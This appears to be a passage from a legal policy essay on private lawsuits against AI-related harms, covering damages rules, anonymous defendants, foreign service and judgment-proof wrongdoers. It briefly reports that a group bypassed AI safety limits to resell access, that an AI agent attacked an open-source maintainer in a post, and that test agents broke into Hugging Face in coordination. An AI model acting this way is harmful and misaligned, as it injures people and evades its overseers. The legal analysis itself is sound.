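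Job discrimination suits reach few violators directly. Burbank and colleagues estimate that in 2004 about 1% of the private employers covered by Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, faced a suit under it. At that rate, an employer would be sued about once a century on average. The law can work only if suits against a few employers also influence the rest.

Critics of private lawsuits also have good arguments. Stephenson describes "strike suits", which plaintiffs bring to extract a settlement from a company that would rather pay than fund its defence. Legislators also tend to write broad rules and trust officials to overlook trivial breaches, as traffic police do, but a private plaintiff has no reason to overlook a breach when suing is profitable. In *Valuing the Deep State Part VIII*, the political theorist Fukuyama blames private litigation for much of what Americans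 dislike about regulation. Others object that voters cannot remove a plaintiff or a federal judge. Farhang replies that Congress wrote about twice as much policy detail into the parts of statutes that rely on lawsuits as into other parts, which leaves courts less to decide.

Stephenson's objection that companies may be reluctant to write industry guidelines if plaintiffs can use them as evidence applies directly to AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already count as evidence in American negligence cases. They welcome this because careful companies could use their safety records as a defence. Both effects are plausible, since companies with good practices gain from a written standard while those with bad practices have a reason to keep it vague.

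Private plaintiffs also choose defendants by what they can collect. Suppose an offshore app with no reachable assets made a fake nude, and a large company with a weak connection to the harm hosted the app. A suit against the app might have a 90% chance of success and still be worth nothing, while a suit against the host with a 10% chance of winning $2 million is worth $200,000 on average. A lawyer will sue the host. This is useful if the host could have stopped the app cheaply, but otherwise it penalises the company for being able to pay.

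### What each repair removes

Legislators can make more claims worth bringing in several ways, each of which removes a different obstacle. The table applies some of them to the woman with the $500 claim, assuming the company would also spend $5,000 on the case.

| Rule | Her average gain from suing | Chance of winning at which she breaks even | Her average gain if the company has no assets |
|---|---|---|---|
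| Each side pays its own costs | −$4,600 | None | −$5,000 |
| Loser pays both sides' costs | −$1,600 | 95% | −$6,000 |
| Company pays her costs if she wins | −$600 | 91% | −$5,000 |
| Fixed award of $5,000, each side pays its own costs | −$1,000 | 100% | −$5,000 |
| Fixed award of $5,000, and company pays her costs if she wins | +$3,000 | 50% | −$5,000 |

Fee shifting makes the loser pay some or all of the winner's legal costs. *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (Shavell, 1982) compares the American system, in which each side pays its own lawyers, with the British system, in which the loser pays for both, and with rules that favour one side. A rule that favours the plaintiff stops legal costs from discouraging suits, but mainly for claims that are almost sure to win.

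Statutory damages remove the need to prove the size of a loss, and they can turn a small claim into a large one. They suit harms that a court would struggle to measure in money, such as those from a fake nude. In the example, they make the suit worthwhile only when combined with fee shifting. No rule in the table helps against a company without assets, because it could not pay statutory damages or the victim's legal fees any more than it could pay ordinary damages.

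Class actions spread the cost of one case over many victims. If the agent cancelled 20,000 bookings, the losses would total $10 million. Lawyers with an 80% chance of winning a quarter of that would expect $2 million, enough to justify a case that cost them $1 million. But Landes and Posner observe that the lawyer in effect owns the claims and can settle them on terms that leave the victims very little. The claims must also have enough in common to form a class, which is difficult when different people made different images of each victim with different tools.

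Combining class actions with fixed awards pressures companies to settle, as critics fear. With fixed awards of $5,000 each, the 20,000 customers could claim $100 million for $10 million of losses. Even with a 90% chance of winning, a company would face an expected loss of $10 million, before its own legal fees.

Longer limitation periods help people who learn of a harm late. Someone may not discover a fake image, or a company's use of her data, until years later. If the deadline runs from discovery, she can still sue, although a small company may have closed by then.

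Making proof easier helps victims when the company holds the evidence. American plaintiffs can demand documents from the other side through discovery, which the legal scholar Paul Carrington called "the American alternative to the administrative state". But since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a plaintiff must state enough facts to make the claim plausible before discovery begins, and a victim of an opaque AI system may not have them. Amir and colleagues think the cost of proving fault in such systems causes the law to be systematically underenforced. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, presume that a product was defective or caused the harm.

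Bans on forced arbitration restore access to court for people who signed it away. Many consumer contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such terms. Law professors supporting the company argued that state attorneys general and federal agencies could police small claims instead. Fitzpatrick (2020), a conservative law professor, found it curious that fellow conservatives made this argument. Bornstein (2019) describes arbitration clauses, stricter pleading rules and narrower class actions as together restricting private enforcement. For AI, a ban would mostly help users, because other victims, such as a girl whose classmate uploads her photograph, have usually not agreed to any terms.

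### Fixed damages against companies that can pay

Illinois adopted several of these repairs in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A business must get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. People whose data it takes without consent can sue for $1,000 if the business was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, plus legal fees. In a 2019 case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint taken at a Six Flags theme park, the state's Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs do not have to show any further injury.

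Facebook provides the best evidence that the law changed conduct. The company agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action over its photo-tagging system, and a judge approved the deal in February 2021. That November, Facebook announced it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason.

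Texas offers a rough comparison. It has had a similar law since 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue. The first suit, against Facebook's parent company Meta, came in February 2022, three months after the shutdown announcement, and Meta settled it for $1.4 billion in 2024. Private plaintiffs had sued years earlier, but the state collected more. The threat of a state suit had some effect even before Texas sued anyone. In 2018, Google withheld a feature that matched selfies to paintings from users in both states.

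The Illinois law also produced the excesses that critics of private enforcement predict. Many of the suits concerned time clocks that scanned workers' fingerprints. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle, with about 9,500 current and former workers in the proposed class, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one award.

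Fixed damages were less useful against Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from billions of photographs copied from the internet. The company could not pay a large award, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in it. That stake was then worth about $52 million, and the victims will do better if Clearview prospers. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union changed Clearview's conduct more directly by stopping it from selling its database to most private companies.

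The largest AI case so far met nearly every condition for a successful suit. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a library was not. He then certified a class of copyright owners. Anthropic was easy to find, it had just raised $13 billion, and its files showed which books it had taken.

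An author who had lost only the price of one book would not have sued to recover it. But US copyright law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 works in the class, damages could have totalled between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class certification, arguing that it faced heavy pressure to settle. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

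Those terms make piracy look like a poor bargain for any developer that can pay, since second-hand copies of the same books cost a few dollars each. But the effect on conduct is narrower than one might expect from the sum, because Anthropic had already begun to buy and scan printed books before the authors sued, and the ruling left it free to train on those books. The class also excluded books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

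### Robocalls

Fixed damages have worked less well against callers who hide their identities. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, people who receive illegal automated calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that the Act's restrictions cover calls with AI-generated voices.

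Ajit Pai, then an FCC commissioner, wrote in 2015 that suits under the law had risen from 14 in 2008 to 1,908 in the first nine months of 2014. He complained that lawyers were going after legitimate domestic businesses, which were more profitable targets than fraudsters abroad. Pai opposed expanding the law, but the economics support him, since a foreign scammer with a false caller ID has a q close to zero and few assets within reach.

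Suing a solvent company can still target the harmful conduct if the company could have prevented it. In a class action against the satellite television company Dish Network, a jury found in 2017 that a dealer selling its service had made more than 51,000 calls to numbers on the national do-not-call list. The jury awarded $400 a call, and the judge tripled the total to about $61 million. Dish could pay, and it could have policed or dropped the dealer.

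The total number of calls did not fall as the suits multiplied. YouMail, a company that blocks robocalls, estimated that Americans received about 30 billion in 2017, 58 billion in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024. These figures include lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders, and calling became cheaper over the period, so they cannot show what would have happened without the law. Lawsuits may well have made banks and retailers more careful about consent, but they did not stop the scammers. Government agencies had trouble with scammers too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015.

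### Whether liability makes people more careful

Medical malpractice is the most studied test of whether liability changes the behaviour of defendants who can pay, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. The results are mixed. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued, and 5 found limited evidence of one.

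Some of the better-designed studies disagree about whether liability makes patients safer. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in states that did not. Preventable injuries to patients gradually became more common where caps applied. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the rule that American soldiers cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, though their families can. Immunity from suit cut spending on inpatient care by about 5%, and patients fared no worse on any measure in the study. Doctors evidently respond to liability, but partly by adding treatment that patients do not need.

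The form of liability may matter more than the amount. In *First Do No Harm?*, a study of American births, Currie and MacLeod (2008) found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more complications in labour. Complications fell, however, when states abolished the rule that let a patient collect the whole award from the richest defendant. After that change, a careless doctor could no longer leave the hospital to pay most of the award. This counts against suing whoever is solvent, at least when the person who took the risk could also pay.

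Malpractice is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Most doctors carry insurance whose price barely reflects their own record, which weakens the threat of a suit, and they also answer to licensing boards. Lawsuits should have more effect on a large developer that pays its own damages. Aviation is a closer comparison because the defendants are manufacturers, but the evidence there is awkward for supporters of liability. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents in those aircraft then fell, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Users of an AI system might also take more care if its developer faced less liability, but a bystander whose face ends up in a fake image can do almost nothing to prevent it.

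Liability seems to deter individuals least. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do something risky in each of a set of scenarios. Each student randomly received one of four versions, which differed only in the legal rules that applied. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risk. The threat of a lawsuit had no statistically significant effect.

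The students reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. But they were adults who had chosen to study law and had just read that they could be sued, so teenagers are probably even harder to deter.

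## Finding and serving an unknown wrongdoer

A victim who does not know who harmed her can file a John Doe suit against an unnamed defendant, then ask the court to order companies to reveal who he is. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, brings more than 3,000 of these suits a year against people who share its films online. It records the internet address behind each download and obtains a court order requiring the internet provider to name the subscriber. Many defendants then settle. Strike 3 can claim fixed statutory damages, its records are recent, the internet providers are American and keep their own records, and the defendants have homes and bank accounts. Most victims of AI harm lack at least one of these advantages.

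### From an account to a name

A complaint against "John Does 1-10" starts the case but gives the plaintiff no power to investigate. In federal court, neither side can normally demand evidence until both have met to plan the case. A plaintiff who has not found the defendant cannot hold that meeting, so she asks the judge for early discovery. Judges usually want a plausible claim, a specific request that is likely to identify the defendant, and some reason to think that other methods would not.

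Suing an unnamed "Doe" defendant may not stop the limitation period from running. Most federal appeals courts hold that a plaintiff who learns the defendant's name after the period has expired cannot simply add it to the complaint, because not knowing a name is different from getting it wrong. Many states pause the limitation period for children, so a child may have years longer to sue than an adult.

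With the court's permission, the plaintiff subpoenas one record holder after another. If someone posted a fake nude on a social network, the network may have an email address and the internet addresses from which he logged in. The internet provider can match an address and time to a subscriber. If he paid for the tool that made the image, a card company or cryptocurrency exchange may also have records that identify him. Providers often delete these records within a year or so, and a virtual private network, which hides a user's own address, can prevent the plaintiff from tracing him at all.

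Tracing may also identify only a household, not the person responsible. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced illegal copying to the internet account of a man who ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors shared the connection. A federal appeals court ruled that paying the internet bill was not enough to make him a plausible infringer.

The victim of an AI-generated image may want to sue the company whose tool made it as well as whoever posted it, but usually nothing in the image shows which tool that was. The best evidence is often on the user's phone. In Radnor, Pennsylvania, a boy admitted making videos of classmates dancing in bikinis, but he no longer had the app or the videos on his phone. The girls' parents believed the videos were worse than that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that police said to the parents that officers had not subpoenaed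 the app or any social media company.

A plaintiff who finds the app may still not know which company made the model. In one suit over AI-made nude images, the plaintiffs named the app and the firm that hosted its models, but had to list the makers of two models as John Does. They could not tell whether "Bytedance" and "WAN" were only labels on the host's website or the products of separate companies.

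### When a court will unmask a speaker

An anonymous poster may have a constitutional right to stay anonymous, so courts also ask how strong the plaintiff's case is. The best-known test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which the software company Dendrite wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements, state a valid claim and produce evidence for each part of it. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the speaker's right to anonymity. Dendrite failed to unmask one critic because it could not show that his posts had harmed the company.

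Other courts ask for less. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a case about blog comments on a town councilman, Delaware's Supreme Court required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to take the case to a jury but dropped the separate balancing step. A Virginia trial court had earlier required little more than a good-faith belief that the plaintiff had a claim. Federal judges also apply a lighter test to illegal file sharing, which they regard as only weakly expressive.

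A girl suing over a fake nude of herself should pass any of these tests, because the image is most of the evidence and no one is likely to defend it as fair comment. The choice of test matters more when the harm consists of words. Two Yale law students sued more than 30 anonymous posters over sexual harassment and threats on the message board AutoAdmit, and a judge refused to block a subpoena that could identify one of them. The students had good lawyers and national press coverage, but two years after filing they had settled with only "a handful" of the posters, according to Claims Journal (2009).

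Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can have a court clerk issue a subpoena ordering a host to identify an alleged infringer, without suing anyone first. The Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Review* (2026) describes a Maryland federal court's refusal to block such a subpoena to the domain registrar GoDaddy as another example of plaintiffs getting around the usual protections for anonymity. If someone turns a woman's selfie into a nude, she normally owns the copyright in the selfie, so she could try this route. If a friend took the photograph, she probably could not, even though she is a victim of the same act.

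### Serving papers abroad

Once the plaintiff has a name, she must formally deliver the court papers to the defendant, which is easy if he lives nearby but can be very hard if he lives in another country. Many countries belong to the Hague Service Convention, under which a government office in the defendant's country usually delivers the papers. This often takes months.

Plaintiffs have tried to save time by emailing complaints to foreign defendants, but American courts are now stopping them. The owner of the children's song "Baby Shark" emailed its complaint to Chinese sellers of alleged counterfeits. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Hague Service Convention forbids serving defendants in China by email, since China has objected to such methods, and upheld a lower court's refusal to grant a default judgment, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart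 Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi*. In May 2026 the appeals court in Chicago ruled the same way in a case that the hat brand Kangol had already won by default, according to IP Update's *Hague Service Convention* (2026).

The Convention does not apply when the plaintiff cannot discover the defendant's address. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a plaintiff who has searched with reasonable diligence may then ask to serve by email. A foreign operator who hides his address completely can therefore be easier to serve than one whose address the plaintiff knows. Courts have also accepted more unusual methods, as in 2022, when a New York judge let the cryptocurrency exchange LCX serve the unknown thieves of about $8 million by sending their wallet a digital token with a link to the court papers. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would reduce the problem for AI by requiring foreign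 developers to appoint someone in the United States to accept court papers.

The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which generally requires that he aimed his conduct at the place where he is sued. In June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas dismissed a minor's suit against the foreign company behind an adult website on jurisdictional grounds, according to *Federal Court Dismisses NCOSE AV Lawsuit Filed in Kansas* (McGrady, 2026). When a claim rests on federal law and no single state has jurisdiction, a plaintiff can sometimes use the defendant's dealings with the country as a whole to establish jurisdiction. A court is more likely to have jurisdiction over a website with American customers who pay in dollars than over one that Americans happen to find.

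### Winning by default

A defendant who receives the papers and ignores them will usually lose by default. The judge accepts the complaint's factual claims about liability but still requires proof of damages, unless a statute fixes them. Enforcing the judgment abroad is difficult because no treaty obliges other countries to enforce American money judgments, and a foreign court may refuse one if the defendant took no part in the case.

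Dish Network, which lost the robocall class action, won a $41.85 million default judgment in November 2025 against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that it accused of ignoring more than 500 complaints about pirate television services. Virtual Systems later failed to get the judgment thrown out. Van der Sar reported in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the company's website still welcomed internet television services and described Ukraine as more tolerant of copyright breaches. The size of the award evidently did little to deter Virtual Systems, which did not expect to pay it.

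Plaintiffs do better by asking for orders that other companies must carry out. Thirteen publishers won $19.5 million by default against the pirate library WeLib in November 2026. The judge also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to disable its domains, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*. The publishers may never collect the money, but the order could keep readers from reaching the library.

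### ClothOff in New Jersey

The teenager who is suing ClothOff has run into several of these obstacles. Her lawyers first sued over people's use of the app, partly because she wanted to know what had happened and which pictures they had used. Some of the claims relied on federal child pornography statutes, so people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Her lawyer Shane Vogt told Indicator that it then became extremely difficult to get information from anybody. A civil jury may hold a defendant's silence against him, which helps the plaintiff win but does not tell her where the image went.

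In October 2025 she sued the app itself in federal court in New Jersey, with help from a Yale Law School clinic. According to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025), the complaint accuses it of offering to undress nearly anyone without safeguards against abuse. The main defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., the company in the British Virgin Islands, and Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings in Minsk who, she alleges, developed and run the service. The Guardian had linked them to ClothOff, so the plaintiff started with names that had taken journalists months to find. ClothOff denies that anyone can make sexual images of children with it and has compared the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop.

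She also named the messaging service Telegram, which hosted bots that gave access to the tool, according to India Weekly's *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images*. Telegram is a nominal defendant, a party included so that the court's order will bind it, not because she accuses it of the wrong. She wants money, the removal of the tool, an order to delete all the fake images, and a ban on the company training AI models on them, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*.

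Service has been the main difficulty. A company in the British Virgin Islands must keep a registered agent there, so the papers can in principle reach it, but a shell company has little to lose by ignoring them. The siblings are harder to serve. If her lawyers know the siblings' address in Minsk, they will probably have to go through the Belarusian authorities. If they know only the city, they may be able to ask for service by email, although the rulings from New York and Chicago do not bind a court in New Jersey.

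In January 2026 John Langford, one of her lawyers, told TechCrunch that the defendants were hard to serve. X, Discord, Google and YouTube had banned ClothOff, as New Jersey 101.5 reported, but people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. The suit was still pending early that year, and no judgment has been reported since. If she wins, it will most likely be by default, and an order against the companies that keep ClothOff online will help her more than an award against its owners.

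Vogt hopes to learn something from the case even if nobody pays. The complaint alleges that several other nudify apps run on ClothOff's technology, and the company's records could confirm it. Those records would have to come from the company, if it takes part in the case, or from a bank, host or payment firm that an American subpoena can reach.

### The Pennsylvania school case

The families in Lancaster have the opposite problem, because they know the boys but not the software companies. The case's title lists the students on one side and the AI companies on the other as Does. Fortune (2026) reports that a juvenile court gave the boys probation in March 2026, when some of the victims in their images were still unidentified. The civil suit names the boys through their parents, and Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint traces the source pictures to yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime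 chats, and their distribution to services including Discord.

These families may find the toolmakers more easily than the New Jersey girl could have. The boys' guilty pleas weaken any claim that answering questions would incriminate them, though federal prosecutors could in theory still charge them. Investigators may have the boys' devices, and Discord is an American company that answers subpoenas.

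Until the families can name those companies, the school is the only institution in the case with a known address and a budget. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the school asked the court in July to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had met its legal duties.

### Suits for domains and servers

Large technology companies also sue people they cannot identify, but they seldom expect money. They seek a court order that lets them take over a criminal group's websites. Microsoft has brought suits of this kind since 2010. The court usually issues the order before the defendants are notified, which reverses the ordinary sequence.

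The company files under seal against John Does and asks for a temporary restraining order before the defendants know about the case, because they would move their servers if they had a day's warning. It argues that the defendants abused its computers and trademarks. If the judge agrees, the order goes to the American firms that manage the domain names, which redirect the sites to servers the company controls. The company notifies the defendants only after that, often by email or on the seized site. The judge then holds a hearing, which the defendants rarely attend, and extends the order.

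Microsoft used the method in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services, altered the services to get past their safety limits, and resold access. Customers used them to make content including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The complaint listed the defendants only as ten Does. After the court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, members began to guess in their chat channels who the Does were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame their colleagues. The seizure helped Microsoft identify the people it was suing, and in February 2025 it named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had also identified two people in the United States.

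In November 2025 Google sued 25 unidentified defendants over Lighthouse, a phishing kit that criminals rented to send fake texts about parcels or tolls and collect card numbers. Google said the kit had harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries. Lighthouse went offline the next day, and its operators complained that somebody had blocked their cloud server. A month later Google sued over another kit, Darcula, which journalists had linked to 884,000 stolen cards.

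| Suit | Defendants | What the plaintiff stopped | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Glupteba botnet, 2021 | Two Russians, 15 Does | Servers that controlled about a million infected computers | Infections fell 78% by Google's count, but a new campaign began in June 2022 |
| Microsoft, Storm-1152, 2023 | Three people in Vietnam | Sites that sold fake Microsoft accounts | The group built a new site, and Microsoft got a second order in 2024 |
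| Microsoft, Storm-2139, 2024 | Ten Does, four of them later named | A site that resold AI access | Microsoft reported that the group could no longer sell through it; other sellers of stolen AI access continued |
| Google, Lighthouse, 2025 | 25 Does | The kit went offline within a day | Google sued over a rival kit a month later |

These figures come mostly from the companies that brought the suits, which have an interest in reporting success. If accurate, they suggest that a seizure can seriously disrupt a determined group for months but rarely shuts it down. The Glupteba defendants did appear in their case. They offered to hand over the botnet's cryptocurrency keys for $1 million each, and the judge sanctioned them and their lawyer.

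Groups may come back because seizures are too infrequent to wipe out their profits. Suppose a group makes a profit of $50,000 a month, and after each seizure it spends $5,000 on a new site and loses half a month's business. A seizure every 18 days would wipe out its profit. If its customers instead return gradually over six months, a seizure about every 33 days would be enough. No plaintiff sues that often, though an operator may give up sooner if he has a better opportunity or fears that the next suit will name him.

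Disruption suits can also hurt bystanders, because the judge hears only one side at first. In 2014 Microsoft took over 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose free service some criminals were using. No-IP said about 4 million addresses of ordinary customers stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

An individual victim could ask for the same kind of order, and the ClothOff suit in effect does. But Microsoft has a permanent team of investigators and lawyers, its trademark on the fake pages, and its own records of the abuse. A girl whose face is in a fake nude has none of these, and a free law clinic can take only a few cases. She is better off if a company has its own reason to sue. Meta, for example, sued the maker of the nudify app CrushAI in Hong Kong in 2025 to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The US government can also act for many victims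 at once. In June 2026 it seized websites that had published deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### Agents with no identifiable operator

Finding a wrongdoer who used an AI agent can take longer because the evidence may be spread across several companies. The agent may have an account with one company, run on a second company's server and call models from several others. After an agent attacked Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, he reported that its anonymous operator told him it switched between models from different suppliers, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

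Shambaugh could have filed a John Doe suit and sent a subpoena to the site where the agent had its account. He would have had to satisfy something like the *Dendrite* test. The post called him a hypocrite and a gatekeeper, which is mostly opinion and protected by American law, so a judge might well have left the operator unnamed. That result seems right if the operator wrote the post, but if the operator did not know about it, it is less clear whose speech the court would be protecting.

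Large numbers of agents make the evidence harder to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with each other and about 700 had joined in. It also reached a tentative view of their motive. METR could do this as an outsider because one company had run all the agents and there were records of what they did and how they reasoned. If 700 strangers had each run one agent, an investigator would have needed records from all 700 people, who would have had strong reason to delete them.

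A plaintiff suing OpenAI would not need to know which 700 agents took part, because the company ran them all. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, explains when the count matters by distinguishing two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each act of an agent to a human or company that can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts agents into separate, lasting units with stable goals, so that the law could address the agents themselves. Thick identification is difficult because an agent can copy itself, split, merge with others or vanish, and what looks like one agent may be several models working together.

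Their solution is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would provide the thin identification. The thick identification would depend on incentives. Agents that control a corporation's money would lose by sharing it with agents that have other aims, so they would be careful about which agents they let act in its name.

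The thin part of the proposal is more urgent for victims, because under today's tort law they need only a person or company to sue. The corporation might make things worse, since an owner could put $1,000 into one, let it run a risky agent and lose only the $1,000. The proposal would help victims only if the corporation had to hold substantial assets and if banks and websites refused to deal with agents outside the system.

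### Identifiers, logs and customer checks

Less ambitious proposals would leave more evidence for an ordinary John Doe suit. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. An identifier could work like a car's number plate. A website would see only a number, and a court order would be needed to learn who operates the agent.

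Some of the tools needed to trace an AI agent's actions to its user already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a site can verify that they came from OpenAI's service. The signature does not reveal the user, but a victim would know which company to subpoena. The subpoena is useful only if the company has kept a log that matches the request to an account.

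Identifiers for AI agents would mostly cover people who were not hiding. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can leave out the signature, and such defendants are the hardest for victims to find. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but an agent can pose as a human user. Identifiers would still narrow the search, just as number plates are useful even though thieves steal them.

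Customer identity checks would link the account to a name. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud computing companies do the same for foreign customers. Most proposals for AI focus on customers who buy enough computing power to train a dangerous model. Running one abusive agent takes very little computing power, so a rule with a high threshold would not help Shambaugh. Removing the threshold would require everyone who rents even a small server, including students, to provide identification.

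People other than victims can also obtain such records. In 2025 a judge in news publishers' copyright suits against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and a later order required it to hand over 20 million conversations with the names removed. The users had nothing to do with the dispute. The Department of Homeland Security also issued summonses to identify people who had posted videos of immigration agents, but withdrew the summonses after opponents accused it of claiming unlimited subpoena power, according to the Media Law Resource Center.

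From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. The regulator found that abusive comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the next year the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, and a rule limited to agents would expose fewer people's data. But the Korean rule had little benefit even though it covered almost everyone, presumably because many abusers did not mind being identifiable.

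The US Supreme Court has protected anonymity for similar reasons. In 1995 it sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A citizen who has an agent send such leaflets today has much the same interest in staying unnamed. Keeping the sender's identifier sealed until a victim passes a test like *Dendrite*'s would protect both that citizen and the victim of a fake nude, provided that the company holding the names keeps them secure and the judge requires evidence before unsealing them.

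## Defendants who cannot pay

Gilles (2006) explains in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that a court judgment only declares a debt, which the victim must then collect from whatever the law lets her take. An individual may own little that creditors can seize, and a company's owners may have put its assets out of reach. Even a large developer with plenty of money may cause a disaster that costs more than the whole company is worth. New rules on debt collection would help against individuals, and new rules on company structure and bankruptcy would help against companies that hold few assets, but neither would enable a developer to pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth.

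### Individuals

Gilles argues that most Americans could not pay a large judgment without insurance, even though most are not poor, because the law protects most of what they have. Federal law shields at least 75% of a worker's wages from ordinary creditors. State laws protect some or all of a person's home equity, and most also protect retirement savings. A mortgage lender collects before the victim does. The victim can rarely freeze the defendant's assets before winning, so the defendant may have several years to move them into a protected form.

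Suppose a man who takes home $800 a week owes $200,000 to a woman whose face he put in a fake nude. She could take at most $200 a week from his wages, or $10,400 a year. With 5% interest, those payments would take 67 years to clear the debt. Pennsylvania and Texas bar most creditors from taking wages at all.

After a car crash, insurance usually pays when the driver cannot, but liability policies almost always exclude deliberate wrongs, such as making a fake nude. Gilles cites 2003 figures showing that claims against individuals cost about $84 billion, of which about 2% came from the personal assets of defendants with too little insurance or none. Companies, by contrast, paid almost a third of their liability costs from their own assets. One lawyer Gilles quotes checks whether he can collect before considering the damages or the defendant's fault.

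Bankruptcy can wipe out a person's debt for harm he caused carelessly and protect his future income. Most debts for deliberate wrongs survive bankruptcy, so the woman in the example could pursue the man for years. An adult with a career ahead of him may fear that even if he has little money now.

Legislators could let victims collect from more of a wrongdoer's income and savings. Gilles points to student loans, for which the US government can take part of a borrower's pay, tax refund or Social Security without a court order. Congress made default harder in 1998, and annual collections had more than doubled by 2004. Using the same powers to collect damages would give many more wrongdoers something to lose, but these powers can be harsh. One collection agency was taking $69 a month from the disability payments of an AIDS patient in Oklahoma.

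### Companies that keep few assets

Taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many victims who won in court could not collect. One man, permanently disabled in an accident, won $3.2 million but settled for $132,000. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how the owners of large fleets protected themselves by splitting the fleet into many companies with two or three cabs each. They also borrowed against the medallions, city licences worth about $275,000 each, so that lenders had first claim on each company's most valuable asset.

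In one simplified example, a taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 in fares. He has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender ranks ahead of the victims, it takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get only the $200 in fares. If the victims rank first, they get the full $500, and the lender charges 11% interest to cover its risk. The owner expects to end up with $180 when the lender ranks first and $150 when the victims do. His extra $30 when the lender ranks first comes out of the victims' expected compensation.

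Putting the lender first nevertheless gives the owner a stronger reason to be careful, because the cheaper loan leaves him $200 to lose in an accident, compared with $167 if the victims rank first. But borrowing more than he needs can remove that reason. If he borrows $500 against the medallion and the fares and spends the extra $200 on himself, he owes the lender everything the business will ever have, so an accident costs him nothing.

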